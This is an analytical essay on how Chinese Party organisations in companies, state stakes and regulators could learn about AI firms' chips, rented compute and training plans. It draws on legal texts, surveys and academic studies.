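# What Beijing learns about AI firms through Party committees, state shareholdings and informal reporting

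## What the state would need to know, and who could tell it

Private companies build most of China's best-known AI models. The Chinese Communist Party and the government may learn about these companies through three informal channels, which don't depend on a standing duty to file anything. Many of the companies host a Party organisation, made up of Party members on the staff. Some have sold a small stake, usually 1%, to a state investor that gets special rights, such as a board seat; the press calls this a golden share. Regulators also call managers in to explain or correct something, a practice known as *yuetan*, or summons. Separately, there are formal registries, the records that firms must file by rule, such as company registration, customs declarations and the approval papers for a data centre.

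The firms fall into two groups. The platform companies are large internet businesses that also build AI models: Alibaba (which began in online shopping), ByteDance (which created TikTok), Tencent (which runs the messaging service WeChat) and Baidu (a search company). The AI start-ups are younger, and models are their main business. The names that come up most are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Platform companies own data centres and sell spare capacity to others, while start-ups rent more of the computing capacity they use, so a good part of it is recorded in other companies' accounts.

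### Compute and training runs

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) defines compute as "the processing power that runs applications". AI firms usually count it in specialised chips. The American company Nvidia makes the ones they most want, and Huawei's Ascend series is a leading Chinese substitute. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute, but a firm can spread that work over many smaller sites.

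The size of a training run is roughly a product of four quantities:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

Suppose a firm has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them for 90 days at 40% of that speed. Together they would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. The chip count sets only an upper limit on the firm's computation. An official with a perfect inventory of the hardware would not know whether the firm had used it to train one large model, answer customers' questions or run hundreds of small experiments.

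Even so, the inventory is worth having, and Sastry and colleagues (2024) gave an early full explanation of why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The compute used to train a model reveals a good deal about what the model will be able to do, more than the compute used to run it reveals about its effects. Large clusters are also hard to hide, because they hold tens of thousands of chips on fast network links and can draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. Location matters too, because it determines whose inspectors can enter and whose government can cut off the supply. Sastry and colleagues caution that clusters will become harder to spot if developers learn to train one model across many scattered data centres, or on weaker chips. Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability, since they produce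 a stronger model from the same chips.

### The facts at issue

The most basic fact about a firm is how many chips it owns, of which kind, and where. Published accounts offer some clues. *腾讯汤道生* (Yang 2026), an interview with the head of Tencent's cloud business, reports that Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, only 3% more than the year before and below its target, and that the company's president blamed the supply of graphics chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent spent another 31.9 billion yuan. A reader can guess from these figures that Tencent found more chips to buy, but the figures don't show which models or how many.

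Chips that a firm obtains through middlemen are harder to count, because the parties have strong reasons not to record the deals. American export rules keep Nvidia's best products out of China. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026.

Capacity rented inside China seems easier to track because every contract has a Chinese supplier, though a customer can have several suppliers. Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang rents out compute, described on the same page of the China Securities Journal how a model developer buys some capacity from Jiuzhang and some from its competitors, then uses both sites together over a fast network. Fang thinks the customer should combine the capacity with its own system. The customer is then the only party that knows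 the total, since each supplier knows only its own contract.

When firms rent computing capacity abroad, the state cannot get information even from the supplier. People in the data-centre industry told Caijing, for *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, that many Chinese AI firms now train models overseas, largely in South-East Asia, and keep inference at home. In November 2026 firms were still hurrying to rent more capacity before Washington could tighten its rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

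The state can't learn the last two items on the list by counting hardware. One is when the firm plans to start its next training run, how many chips the run will use and how long it will last. The other is what the firm's laboratory has already found, including the test scores of unreleased models, failed runs, and new methods that get more out of the same number of chips. A few dozen people in a firm may know these things, and the information can change in a week.

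### The agencies and their files

Three bodies question AI firms most often. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, started with online content and extended its reach to data and algorithms between 2020 and 2022, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In that period it also set up a compulsory registry of algorithms, which it later adapted for generative AI. A firm must file with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Guangzhou industry bureau's instructions for firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, list what the firm submits: a description of the service and the algorithm, information on training data and content review, and test accounts, including one with the extra moderation layer switched off. The provincial office tests the model, then the national office reviews it. ChinaTalk's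 *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes several rounds of this direct testing. More than 700 products had completed the process by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025), so the CAC has had access to a large number of finished models.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) collects information on hardware. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told firms in *关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) that, for the ministry's 2024 survey, operators had to register every computing centre above 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. That threshold is 250 kilowatts, around a hundredth of what a large training cluster draws, so no such cluster in China would fall below it. Three months later, MIIT, the state planners and the National Data Administration issued a fuller questionnaire.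 According to the Shanghai commission's *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), it covers the number of chips, the share made in China, investment, and racks in use, for sites already built, under construction or planned. It went to the telecoms, data-centre and cloud companies that run the facilities, and none of its questions covers what tenants are training.

Officials needed the surveys because they lacked good information of their own. In September 2026 the state news agency's Zhou (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, listed an unclear resource base and lagging monitoring among the problems that the MIIT-guided national computing platform was meant to fix. All 31 provinces had connected to the platform by then, but the first ten had only just joined a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. Connecting a province also doesn't mean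 that every machine in it is monitored. At the end of March 2026, a national monitoring and dispatch platform reached about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to CGTN (2026).

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, focuses on investment and growth. It was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC, and the Carnegie Endowment reads that order as a sign of rank among competing agencies. Compute data would help the NDRC plan where the next data centres and power lines go.

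The formal registries record finished public services and domestic buildings. They show the chips a firm owns and houses in China, if the firm declares them honestly. Chips it rents in China appear mostly as the landlord's capacity. The registries do not show undeclared chips from middlemen, rentals abroad, or the timing and size of training runs. The Guangzhou filing list has no entry for compute. A 2024 standard for generative AI, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for a security assessment of the hardware supply chain, but that assessment is not a count of chips. Laboratory results come out only when a model nears launch or a developer applies to list its shares. The Shanghai Stock Exchange expects applicants under its rules for large-model companies to disclose the scale of their models and recent rankings.

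### Five steps from the firm to the state

Whatever the registries miss, someone inside the firm or close to it may still know. For that knowledge to become the state's, five things have to happen:

1. Someone in the channel has access to the fact.
2. That person has a duty or a motive to report it.
3. The person understands it well enough to report the part that matters.
4. The report reaches an agency that can use it.
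5. The agency can check it.

An accountant at a start-up might also belong to its Party branch. Suppose the start-up has rented 1,000 servers in Malaysia, each with eight chips, for three months. At the speeds assumed earlier, they can perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, enough for a serious training run. If a Singapore subsidiary signed the contract, the accountant never sees the invoice. An accountant who does see it may see no reason to mention a supplier's bill, or may report it only as "overseas cloud services", which is accurate but doesn't reveal the training. A more detailed report may go to a district Party office that handles membership and study sessions and doesn't usually write to MIIT. If MIIT does hear of the servers, the start-up can say they handle foreign customers, and the ministry's inspectors have no right to enter the Malaysian site to check. In each case,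 MIIT doesn't learn that a training run is under way.

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). With three independent channels of that quality, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise to about 42%. Real steps and channels are not independent, so these estimates could be too low or too high. An engineer who can see the training schedule also understands it, which makes the chain more likely to succeed. But three channels that all depend on what the same chief executive chooses to disclose are closer to one channel.

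Firms can have reasons to disclose information to the state as well as reasons to withhold it. Shanghai subsidises firms that rent compute from unrelated suppliers for model development, under its economy commission's *关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). A start-up that applies for the money tells the city about a rental it might otherwise not have disclosed. A firm with smuggled chips has reason to hide them from both the US and Chinese governments, because the US government enforces its export rules and Chinese regulators have questioned firms about their purchases from Nvidia.

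The checking step matters because an unconfirmed report, though still useful to an official who has nothing else, is less useful when the source gains by slanting it. Officials seem to expect some slanting. The Shanghai commission made each company answerable for the figures it sent to the 2025 survey and promised to trace bad data back to its origin. Within China, officials can test some of what they hear. The commission's *关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) includes computing facilities of 800 racks or more in the city's 2026 energy inspections, and an electricity bill that does not fit the declared number of chips could indicate a false declaration. It is harder to establish what the chips are doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open research question whether anyone can reliably tell from processor activity that a machine is training a model, running one,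 or doing something unrelated to AI.

### Knowledge and influence

A channel into a firm does not guarantee influence over it, and neither guarantees knowledge of what the firm is doing. Officials need very little information to give an order, though discussions of the Chinese state often assume that a government able to give orders must also be well informed. Yu describes how procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance steer state-linked clouds and data centres away from Nvidia and towards Chinese chips. Officials can issue such guidance, and see purchases shift, without knowing how many Nvidia chips any one company already has. The guidance may even leave them less informed, since a firm that expects to be told to stop using a chip has a reason to be vague about how many it has.

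The reverse also happens. Anyone with Tencent's accounts knew in 2025 that the company was short of chips, and knowing it produced none.

Between 2020 and 2022 the government showed how much force it could apply to technology companies. It halted the stock-market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. State entities also took board seats in some technology companies. Yet when DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, China's leaders were "seemingly surprised by their developers' success", in the words of the Carnegie Endowment. This is an outside reading of how the leadership behaved afterwards, and leaders could have been surprised by the result even if they had a fair idea of how many chips DeepSeek had. Still, the episode suggests that a state strong enough to stop a listing overnight may not know what a laboratory is about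 to release.

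## How Party organisations inside companies work

Of the three informal channels, only the Party organisation is made up of people who work at the company every day. Regulators meet a firm's managers occasionally and state-appointed directors see board papers, whereas Party members may be writing the training code. But the Party built its company branches mainly to recruit and manage its own members, which shapes what a branch has to report upward.

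### The legal basis

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any enterprise with "three or more full Party members" (Article 30 of the 2022 version, in the English text carried by China Daily, 2023). New recruits count only after a year on probation. According to a Xinhua commentary of November 2026, the Party has more than 100 million members, or about 7% of China's 1.4 billion people. At that rate, a firm that hired people at random would have three members, on average, once it had 42 employees. An AI laboratory would probably reach three sooner, since graduates are more likely than other people to belong to the Party.

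A higher Party body must approve each new organisation. Larger firms need several branches, because the Party's trial regulations on branch work normally limit each branch to 50 members. A committee then oversees the branches.

Under Article 33 of the Party constitution, a Party organisation in a company outside the public sector carries out the Party's policies there and must "guide and oversee" the firm's observance of state law. It also leads the trade union and the Communist Youth League, protects the interests of all parties and promotes the firm's healthy development. The article gives it no part in business decisions and no right to know about them in advance.

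National law also requires companies to accommodate Party units. The Company Law of 1993 required firms to let them operate, as Jérôme Doyon, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, recounts in Asia Times. Article 18 of the current version, in force since July 2024, keeps that rule and obliges the company to provide the necessary conditions for Party activities. The securities regulator's 2018 governance code made a similar demand of companies listed in mainland China, according to *Against Atrophy* (2019), an article from the American think tank CNAS. The code does not cover Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu because they are listed in Hong Kong or New York, but the Company Law applies to their mainland operating companies. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 mostly refers back to the Party's own rules. It provides that Party organisations in private firms act under the Party's constitution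 and internal regulations, and give political guidance. Neither the Company Law nor the Private Economy Promotion Law entitles a Party branch to inspect the company's records.

The most recent text is the Central Committee's decision on Party self-governance, adopted at the end of October 2026. One of its aims is to extend Party-building, the founding and strengthening of Party organisations, in what officials call new economic organisations. Xinhua's *CPC to promote Party building in emerging sectors* (2026) explains that this category includes private companies. The decision calls on the Party to "deepen and expand" its organisations and its work there. Wu Hansheng, the first head of the Party's Central Social Work Department, quoted that passage in the People's Daily in December 2026.

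According to the Xinhua commentary's summary, one clause of the decision calls for a working mechanism to carry instructions down, report grassroots conditions up and solve problems jointly. The clause concerns Party bodies at every level, and the commentary's examples of grassroots work are emptying villages, very large housing estates, and couriers and drivers who work through apps. Huang Jianfa, a deputy head of the Party's Organisation Department, presented the decision to the press on 30 October and spoke of coverage, appeal and cohesion in new economic organisations. Neither Huang nor the commentary listed equipment or business plans among the things that a company branch should report. Officials who want more from the branches could still cite the clause, because "grassroots conditions" could cover almost anything, including a shortage of chips.

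### Who runs it and who pays

Members elect the branch's secretary for three to five years, and the Party body above approves the result. Between congresses, that higher body may also transfer the head of an organisation below it or appoint a new one. These rules give the higher body considerable formal control, but most of the candidates already work for the company. Doyon argues that this limits what the Party can do through them, because employees cannot easily challenge their employers.

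How a Party branch behaves depends a lot on which employee gets its top post. If the owner or chief executive takes it, the branch serves the firm's interests, and Doyon notes that some branches turn into family clubs when the head of the company gives the top Party positions to relatives. Appointing another manager is more disruptive because the post gives that person more power inside the firm. A manager in a struggle with the founder might have reasons to talk to the district Party committee that the founder lacks.

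This arrangement is poorly suited to learning about compute. The founder of an AI start-up knows exactly how many chips it has rented, but has the most to lose if officials dislike the number. A junior employee who handles Party paperwork can speak more freely to district officials but probably knows little about compute. The Party also sends "Party-building instructors" into firms that have no branch of their own. The founder can't fire them because they come from outside, but they don't sit in on engineering meetings. The October decision calls for a better system of choosing and sending them.

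Small firms often share a Party branch. Doyon describes joint branches, which the Party uses to cover several companies when none has enough members for its own. A start-up's engineers seem unlikely to discuss the date of their next training run at a meeting with staff from a neighbouring company, who may be competitors.

Members of a Party organisation pay dues, but the company it observes usually pays most of the organisation's costs. Doyon puts the company's contribution at around 1% of personnel spending. A start-up with 300 employees who cost an average of 800,000 yuan a year each would then contribute 2.4 million yuan a year, enough for a full calendar of lectures and outings and perhaps a member of staff to organise them.

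Some Party-linked bodies want these organisations to do much more. The All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official association for private business, has urged firms to let the Party lead personnel management and recommends a monitoring structure under Party leadership to watch employees for "abnormal behavior" and deal with breaches of discipline. Doyon warns that it is difficult to tell how far firms follow this advice, since fieldwork in China has become harder. CNAS reports that Party representatives in foreign companies did ask for a say in layoffs and promotions in the years after 2015.

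In these examples the Party is interested in people, and so is the procedure its constitution sets for admitting new members. Two full members must recommend the applicant after looking into their character, record and performance at work. The branch then makes its own enquiries and votes, and the Party body above it appoints members to interview the applicant before approving the admission. A district Party office might therefore learn a fair amount about a young engineer at an AI laboratory without learning what the engineer is working on.

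### The line upward

Five kinds of body share responsibility for the Party branches in private firms, according to Wu. The local Party committee has overall leadership, and its organisation department, which handles personnel, sets the general direction. Social work departments guide Party work in private firms and similar organisations. Industry regulators are supposed to promote it in their own sectors. The subdistrict, township or industrial park manages the branches on its territory and handles whatever the others leave.

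The Central Committee decided in 2023 to create a central social work department, with counterparts in provinces, cities and counties. For a start-up in a Shanghai office tower, the immediate superior is probably a subdistrict office or the staff of a Party centre in the building, with the district's social work department above them. These officials are responsible for couriers and trade associations as well as technology companies, and their work does not require them to understand AI computing hardware.

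Article 10 of the Party constitution sets out the general reporting duty. Lower organisations must "report on their work" to higher ones and ask them for instructions, and both sides must exchange information. For a company branch, "their work" means recruiting members, collecting dues, holding meetings and running study sessions. The constitution also requires the branch to send up particular decisions, such as the admission of a new member or the election of a secretary. Others are responsible for reporting on the company's own work, including what it buys and which models it trains.

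*党建+业务，激发新经济组织活力* (2026), a People's Daily feature on Party-building in private firms, gives an example of a successful branch's reported achievements. At Rilian, a maker of X-ray inspection equipment in Chongqing, the district committee for Party work in private firms guided the branch through ten sessions between January and October. Members made more than 60 useful suggestions, and the company credits the branch with over 10 million yuan in savings and added income across three years. Members have also led 38 important patent applications since the start of 2025. More than 70% of the core managers and technical leads are Party members, so the branch could have supplied a detailed account of the company's technology, but the published figures are those that make a branch look active.

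Higher-level officials have reasons to collect figures of this kind. The October decision puts weight on the yearly appraisals in which Party secretaries account for their grassroots Party-building. A district secretary needs to show branches founded and activities held, and an accurate report on one start-up's rented servers would do little to improve the secretary's score.

Business information does sometimes pass through this channel, and the same feature gives an example from Ningbo. In May 2025 the city's Haishu district set up one Party committee for the whole cross-border e-commerce trade, instead of a branch in each small exporter. A company vice president is its secretary, and owners or heads of leading firms fill the seven committee seats. The district's social work department takes the lead, the commerce bureau advises, and customs and tax officials join some of the discussions.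 Exporters explain their difficulties at monthly meetings. In one case, a factory owner had a warehouse full of goods that a foreign buyer had abandoned, and the trade association found another buyer.

The owner told the association about the unsold stock because the factory was close to shutting down and help was available. An AI firm that wanted cheaper electricity or a share of a city's computing centre could ask for it through a similar committee. Officials would then learn roughly how short of compute the firm was, though the firm would describe the shortage in the way that best supported its request.

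Wu admits that the system is still thin. Wu writes that new fields have many organisations and employees, but that the Party has few effective ways of working there and few people to do it. Its coverage is not complete or effective enough, and the base is "relatively weak". Officials often describe problems this way when they are asking for more resources, so Wu may be overstating the weakness a little. Even so, the admission is unusual from the official who built up the department responsible.

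### The state-owned company

In a state-owned company the Party committee has far more power. Article 33 of the Party constitution gives it a leadership role and has it "discuss and decide on major issues". The Party's January 2020 trial regulations for state-owned enterprises require the committee to discuss major business matters before the board or the managers decide them. The committee's secretary usually also chairs the board.

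Zeng (2024), in *Corporate Governance in China*, describes the Party organisation as the de facto highest decision-making body in state-owned firms. Between September 2020 and March 2021, Zeng interviewed 41 people with first-hand knowledge of Chinese companies, including 14 in-house lawyers at state-owned enterprises, eight at other companies and seven private entrepreneurs. The Party controls state firms by choosing their senior managers and through its role in big decisions. According to Zeng, control shifted from government agencies to Party organisations between the early 2000s and 2018. The latest Company Law then wrote the Party's leadership in state-owned firms into national law for the first time.

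If a state-owned telecoms operator wants to buy 10,000 chips for a new computing centre, the proposal goes to the Party committee before the board votes, presumably with a price, a supplier and a purpose attached. This creates a written record inside the Party's own structure, and higher officials know where to find it. When a private company makes the same purchase, the founder and the board can approve it without telling the Party branch. The branch secretary would then learn of it only through their other job at the company.

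Zeng found that shareholders come first in private companies and dominate the directors and managers. The Party occasionally intervenes for political reasons, and it can do so through courts, regulators and legislation without holding any shares. Companies in which the state is a minority owner fall between private and state-owned companies, and the role of their Party organisations varies widely. The platform companies that have sold 1% stakes to state investors belong somewhere in this middle group. Some private firms have also written a role for the Party into their articles of association. Doyon says most of these firms have mixed ownership or political connections.

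Johnson (2023) argues in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, a Hoover Institution essay, that this contrast is out of date. In Johnson's view, private companies have fused with the party-state and are "no longer private in any meaningful sense". Johnson treats the Party's discipline inspectors as the main instrument of control, supported by the security services and local governments. Zeng and Johnson disagree less about the facts than this suggests, since both accept that the Party can make a private company do what it wants. Johnson's case is largely about that influence, not about what the Party knows.

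### At the AI firms

Public evidence on Party organisations at AI companies comes mostly from state media. The AI Tower on Shanghai's West Bund houses StepFun, dozens of other technology firms and nearly 3,000 researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. It also has a 2,200-square-metre Party and public service centre with yoga classes and resident cats. Xinhua's *The Party in action* (2026) reports that when StepFun's staff raised concerns about parking fees and the cost of meals, the centre negotiated discounts with the property managers and service providers. Ms Cui, who oversees Party affairs at StepFun, had expected a place for meetings and routine paperwork and was surprised by how useful the centre was.

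Xinhua wrote the article to present local Party networks as friendly and practical, so it is very unlikely to have mentioned sensitive reporting, and its examples cannot prove that StepFun's branch never discusses compute. Still, the account matches what Doyon found in most private firms, where branches do little more than hold study sessions and social events. The centre also works with a nearby incubator to find free temporary offices for young companies. Its staff would learn from this which firms were growing, which is real but modest commercial information.

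Transn, a language-technology company, makes a large model called Rendu. The People's Daily featured the company on 30 October 2026, the day after the Central Committee adopted its decision. Transn's Party organisation began in 2009 with seven members, became a full committee in 2018, and now has 117 members in five branches. The committee's secretary, Fu Qiang, is also a vice president of the company.

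According to Fu, Transn had to choose in 2022 between building on someone else's model, which was easier but left the technology in other hands, and developing its own from scratch. The Party committee met several times and repeatedly asked members for their opinions before the company decided to develop its own. The company then formed a team of 13, nine of them Party members, and the leading members signed pledges to take on the hardest problems. Transn released the model, Rendu, in 2024. Fu says it needs much less compute to train and run than models of similar performance.

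If the account is accurate, Transn's committee discussed the kind of question that outside officials would want to know about, roughly two years before the model came out. The people who could have told those officials how many chips the project needed belonged to Party branches. This is the strongest published example described here of access at a Chinese AI developer.

There are good reasons to discount the story, though. Fu is the only source for the decision and holds both of the posts that the story presents favourably. The committee has won provincial and city awards for its Party work, so it is a showpiece and poor evidence about the average firm. The article's theme was that Party-building helps business, and a company that wanted to please the newspaper could easily describe a management meeting as a Party meeting, since mostly the same people attended both. Even if the story is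 accurate, it doesn't show information leaving the company. Fu describes the committee consulting its members but mentions no report to the district, the city or any ministry.

The large platform companies publish less about their Party organisations. Johnson found in case studies that Alibaba and Ant Group have complex Party organisations, which they rarely mention in investor documents. ByteDance remained opaque despite years of hostile press attention to its ties with the state. Johnson relied on public and online sources, and acknowledges that nobody can independently verify them.

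Yintao Yu, a former head of engineering at ByteDance's American business, sued the company in 2023 over a dismissal in 2018. Yu made the much-publicised allegation that a Party committee inside ByteDance had the highest level of access to all the company's data, including data stored in the United States. ByteDance called the claims baseless. The allegation is unproven and comes from one side of an employment dispute, so it is very weak evidence. It also concerns a period before ByteDance was training large language models, and access to a user database would not by itself reveal how many chips the company planned to rent.

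### A compute plan and the five steps

Suppose a start-up's Party secretary is also the vice president in charge of infrastructure. In March the founder decides to rent 8,000 chips from two suppliers for a training run in June. The secretary negotiates both contracts, so the first of the five steps, access, is complete on the day of the decision.

Information about the plan to rent chips is most likely to stop at the second step, when the secretary would have to report it. Neither the Party constitution nor the Company Law requires the secretary to do so, because renting chips is the company's work rather than the Party branch's. The secretary also has little reason to report the plan unless the start-up is hoping for a subsidy.

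The duty is a little stronger if the firm is breaking the law. A branch must oversee the company's compliance, which would include chips that a middleman had smuggled past Chinese customs. Article 4 also gives members the right to report violations by other members, so an ordinary engineer in the branch could report the secretary. But in this example the secretary, who is responsible for oversight, signed the contracts. A secretary who had no part in the purchase could report it more freely but would be less likely to know about it.

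The branch's next activity report may still hint at the plan. The secretary could well write that Party members were leading the effort on an important new model, much as Transn did in the newspaper. The secretary knows what that sentence leaves out, but the subdistrict official who reads it has no reason to ask about the number of chips. The third step therefore fails, even though the person at the start of the chain is an expert.

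As for the fourth, the report would next go to the social work department, which has no use for it. The October decision could shorten the route, because it presses industry regulators to take responsibility for Party work in their sectors. Wu repeats the slogan that whoever manages an industry must also manage its Party-building. If a city created a Party committee for AI companies, modelled on Ningbo's and including the local industry bureau, the committee would at least have someone who understood the subject. The existing industry committees Wu cites cover transport, app-based delivery and couriers.

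The last step is checking the information. A district Party office can compare a branch's membership roll with its dues payments, or send someone to sit in on a meeting. But it would need the contracts or the suppliers' records to confirm the figure of 8,000 chips, and it has no routine way to collect either.

Officials can also ask the secretary for information rather than wait for the secretary to volunteer it. The Party constitution requires lower Party organisations to carry out the decisions of higher ones, and a member who refuses an instruction risks discipline, up to expulsion. Even a small branch must have someone responsible for discipline inspection. A secretary who would not have mentioned the June training run might therefore describe it in detail if a senior Party official asked about it directly. But the official would need to know enough to ask, and would have to ask before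 June for the answer to be of much use.

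## What studies of Party organisations in private firms have found

The start-up in the last example had a Party secretary whom officials could question, but many private firms have no Party organisation. Estimates of the share with such an organisation range from under half to nearly three-quarters. They differ mostly because the compilers counted different firms. Scholars have also studied what these organisations do, mostly by comparing company charters and accounts and more rarely by interviewing managers.

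### How many firms have one

The All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce and several Party and state bodies have surveyed private firms about every two years since 1993. In 2018, 48.3% of the 3,973 firms in the sample had a Party organisation, according to *Party Committees in the Private Sector*, an analysis by MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed. The share had been 35.6% in 2012, when Xi Jinping became Party leader. Most of the growth came before 2012. The share rose from 4% to 27.4% under Jiang Zemin, who led the Party until 2002, and levelled off at around 35% under Hu Jintao.

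Firm size explains a lot of the variation in which firms have a Party organisation. Of the firms without one, 84% said they employed too few Party members to form one. If Party members made up 7% of staff, the national average, a firm of 20 people would have about a 16% chance of having the three members needed, and a firm of 100 about a 97% chance. Party organisations would therefore be common in large firms and rare in small ones even if officials pressed all firms equally hard.

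The federation's figures fit this pattern. In its 2019 report on the 500 private companies with the highest revenue, 92.4% had a Party organisation. In the 2018 survey, 61.7% of manufacturers had one, compared with only 26.2% of wholesalers and retailers, many of which are tiny. The share also varied by region, from 58.7% in the north-west to 31.5% in the south, but size is a less obvious reason for that gap.

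The higher figure, about 73%, comes from the Party's own Organisation Department, according to *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (Almén and Carlsson, 2025), a study for two Swedish research institutes. The Department's statistics for 2017, published in June 2018, show that 73.1% of private firms had a Party organisation, up from 58.3% in 2013. *CCP BRANCHES PRESENT IN PRIVATE ENTERPRISES*, a note by the Indian think tank CCAS, gives an official figure of 68% for the end of 2016. The 73% figure is almost nine years old, and the Department's June 2026 bulletin gives no percentage, only a count of 1.692 million Party organisations in enterprises of all kinds at the end of 2025.

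Chance can't explain a gap of 25 percentage points, since the sampling error would have been under two points if the federation had drawn its 3,973 firms at random. Almén and Carlsson suggest that the two sources may differ over whether to include companies that have no Party members, and the official counts support this. The Organisation Department counted 1.87 million Party organisations in companies in 2017. If those represented 73.1% of firms, the department was counting about 2.6 million firms in total (1.87 ÷ 0.731). But China's State Council (2019) reported that the national economic census had found 15.61 million private firms at the end of 2018. The Party's percentage therefore seems to be based on about one private firm in six. As a share of all 15.61 million, 1.87 million organisations would be about 12%.

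Figures from Shandong province support the same conclusion. In 2017 the Party's instructors there dealt with 83,409 private firms, supposedly 79% of the total. That implies the province had only about 106,000 private firms for some 100 million people.

The federation's figure is probably too high as well. If 48.3% of the 15.61 million private firms had a Party organisation, that would be 7.5 million firms, four times the number of organisations the Party counted. Joint branches, which serve several small companies, could explain part of the gap. But the survey probably also over-represented larger and better-connected firms, as one might expect when an official association runs it.

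The trend over time is also hard to interpret. One series that scholars use puts coverage at 6% in 2003, 21% in 2010 and 73% in 2017. The official figure for 2013 was already 58.3%, so coverage would have had to almost triple between 2010 and 2013. The Party ordered a push into private firms in 2012, but a change in the counting probably also contributed, because the federation's surveys show no such increase.

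The number of organisations then fell to 1.47 million in 2019 and rose to 1.6 million in 2023. Almén and Carlsson find the fall hard to interpret because they knew of no reports that private companies had disbanded their Party organisations. However, in 2016 the Party closed 15% of its branches in Shandong's private sector during a national campaign against members it considered unfit. The Organisation Department may also have switched from counting the firms that a branch covers to counting the branches themselves.

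Meanwhile, the number of companies has multiplied. Xinhua's *96.4 pct of Chinese business entities from private sector* (2024) gives a total of nearly 55.18 million private companies in May 2024, though this figure comes from the market regulator and probably includes many that do little business. Even if each of the 1.692 million organisations belonged to a different private company, they would cover only about 3% of the total. The June 2026 bulletin nevertheless states that Party organisations now exist in practically every place that ought to have one. Both can be true if a firm "ought" to have one only when it employs at least three Party members. But six months later Wu Hansheng complained about incomplete coverage, which suggests that some of those firms also lack one.

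The figures for foreign companies differ even more. CCAS repeats an official claim that 70% of foreign-funded firms had a Party organisation at the end of 2016. MacroPolo used data from Hangzhou city officials, who found Party organisations in only 12% of the city's foreign enterprises.

These disputes are mostly about small firms and matter less for the companies that build large AI models. The platform companies are all big enough that they almost certainly have a Party organisation, and a start-up with a few hundred employees very probably has the three Party members needed to form one. How much the Party organisation does can still differ widely between these companies.

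### Party clauses in company charters

A company's charter sets out who makes which decisions, and listed companies have to publish theirs, so researchers can use charters to measure the Party's formal role without access to the firm. In 2015 the leadership began requiring state-owned enterprises to write the Party into their charters. In 2017 the government agency that holds the state's shares in the largest of these enterprises circulated ten model clauses. Some are symbolic, such as a reference to the Party constitution. Others give the Party organisation power over major decisions, in effect ranking it above the board. The rest call for the same people to hold Party and company posts, and for the Party to supervise staff.

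Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, checked which listed companies adopted such clauses between 2015 and 2018. The policy did not apply to private firms, and Lin and Milhaupt could find no public statement in which the government suggested that they follow it. Ownership did not fully determine which firms amended their charters. About 10% of the state firms failed to comply, while nearly 6% of the private ones adopted the clauses.

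Lin and Milhaupt concede that adoption rates of 90% among state firms and 6% among private firms are not very far from 100% and 0%. Their argument depends more on which firms were exceptions. State firms complied less often when they had large outside shareholders, or when several layers of companies separated them from the government. Private firms voluntarily adopted clauses more often when their directors or chief executives had political connections. The clauses that private firms chose were mostly symbolic.

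Lin and Milhaupt therefore read much of private firms' adoption of these clauses as a signal of loyalty. A private company in China needs to keep the Party's favour if it wants to grow, and a symbolic clause shows goodwill without giving the Party organisation a vote on anything. An owner handing over control would have needed to adopt the clauses on decisions and appointments. Officials may have pressured some of these firms in private. Such pressure would leave no public statement, and well-connected directors are the most likely to feel it.

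Charter clauses about the Party spread quickly after 2018. By 2022 almost half of the private companies listed in mainland China had one. About 82% of those companies used the Company Law's standard sentence about providing for Party activities. The other 18%, or perhaps 9% of all listed private firms, adopted stronger clauses. Among firms that amended their charters, stronger clauses were most common in finance (33%) and property (27%), compared with below 8% in commerce.

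This wave is weaker evidence of loyalty than the first few adoptions, which stood out because almost no other firms had done the same. The securities regulator's 2018 governance code had told listed companies to accommodate Party organisations, so a firm that copied the standard sentence in 2021 may just have been following the rules.

Mueller, Wen and Wu, whose work Almén and Carlsson summarise, examined annual reports from 4,089 listed companies between 2011 and 2021 and found a sharp rise in political language after 2017. By 2021, more than 27% of the companies mentioned Xi Jinping. State firms used political language more than private ones, and companies with some foreign ownership used it least.

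Lin has also studied, with Chen and Guo, how Party-building affected companies' market value, mainly in state-owned firms. Share prices reflect what investors expect the Party to do to a company, so they don't show how much the Party learns about it. Investors could sharply lower their valuation of a company because it had a Party committee, even if that committee had never seen the company's accounts.

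### What changes inside the company

Other researchers compare private firms with and without a Party branch, and Almén and Carlsson review several of these comparisons. Dong, Luo and Wei found that firms with branches were more likely to provide social insurance. Yan and Xu found that these firms offered more stable jobs and signed more labour contracts. Liu and colleagues found more innovation in firms where the Party took part in governance. Other studies have linked branches to charitable donations and greener technology.

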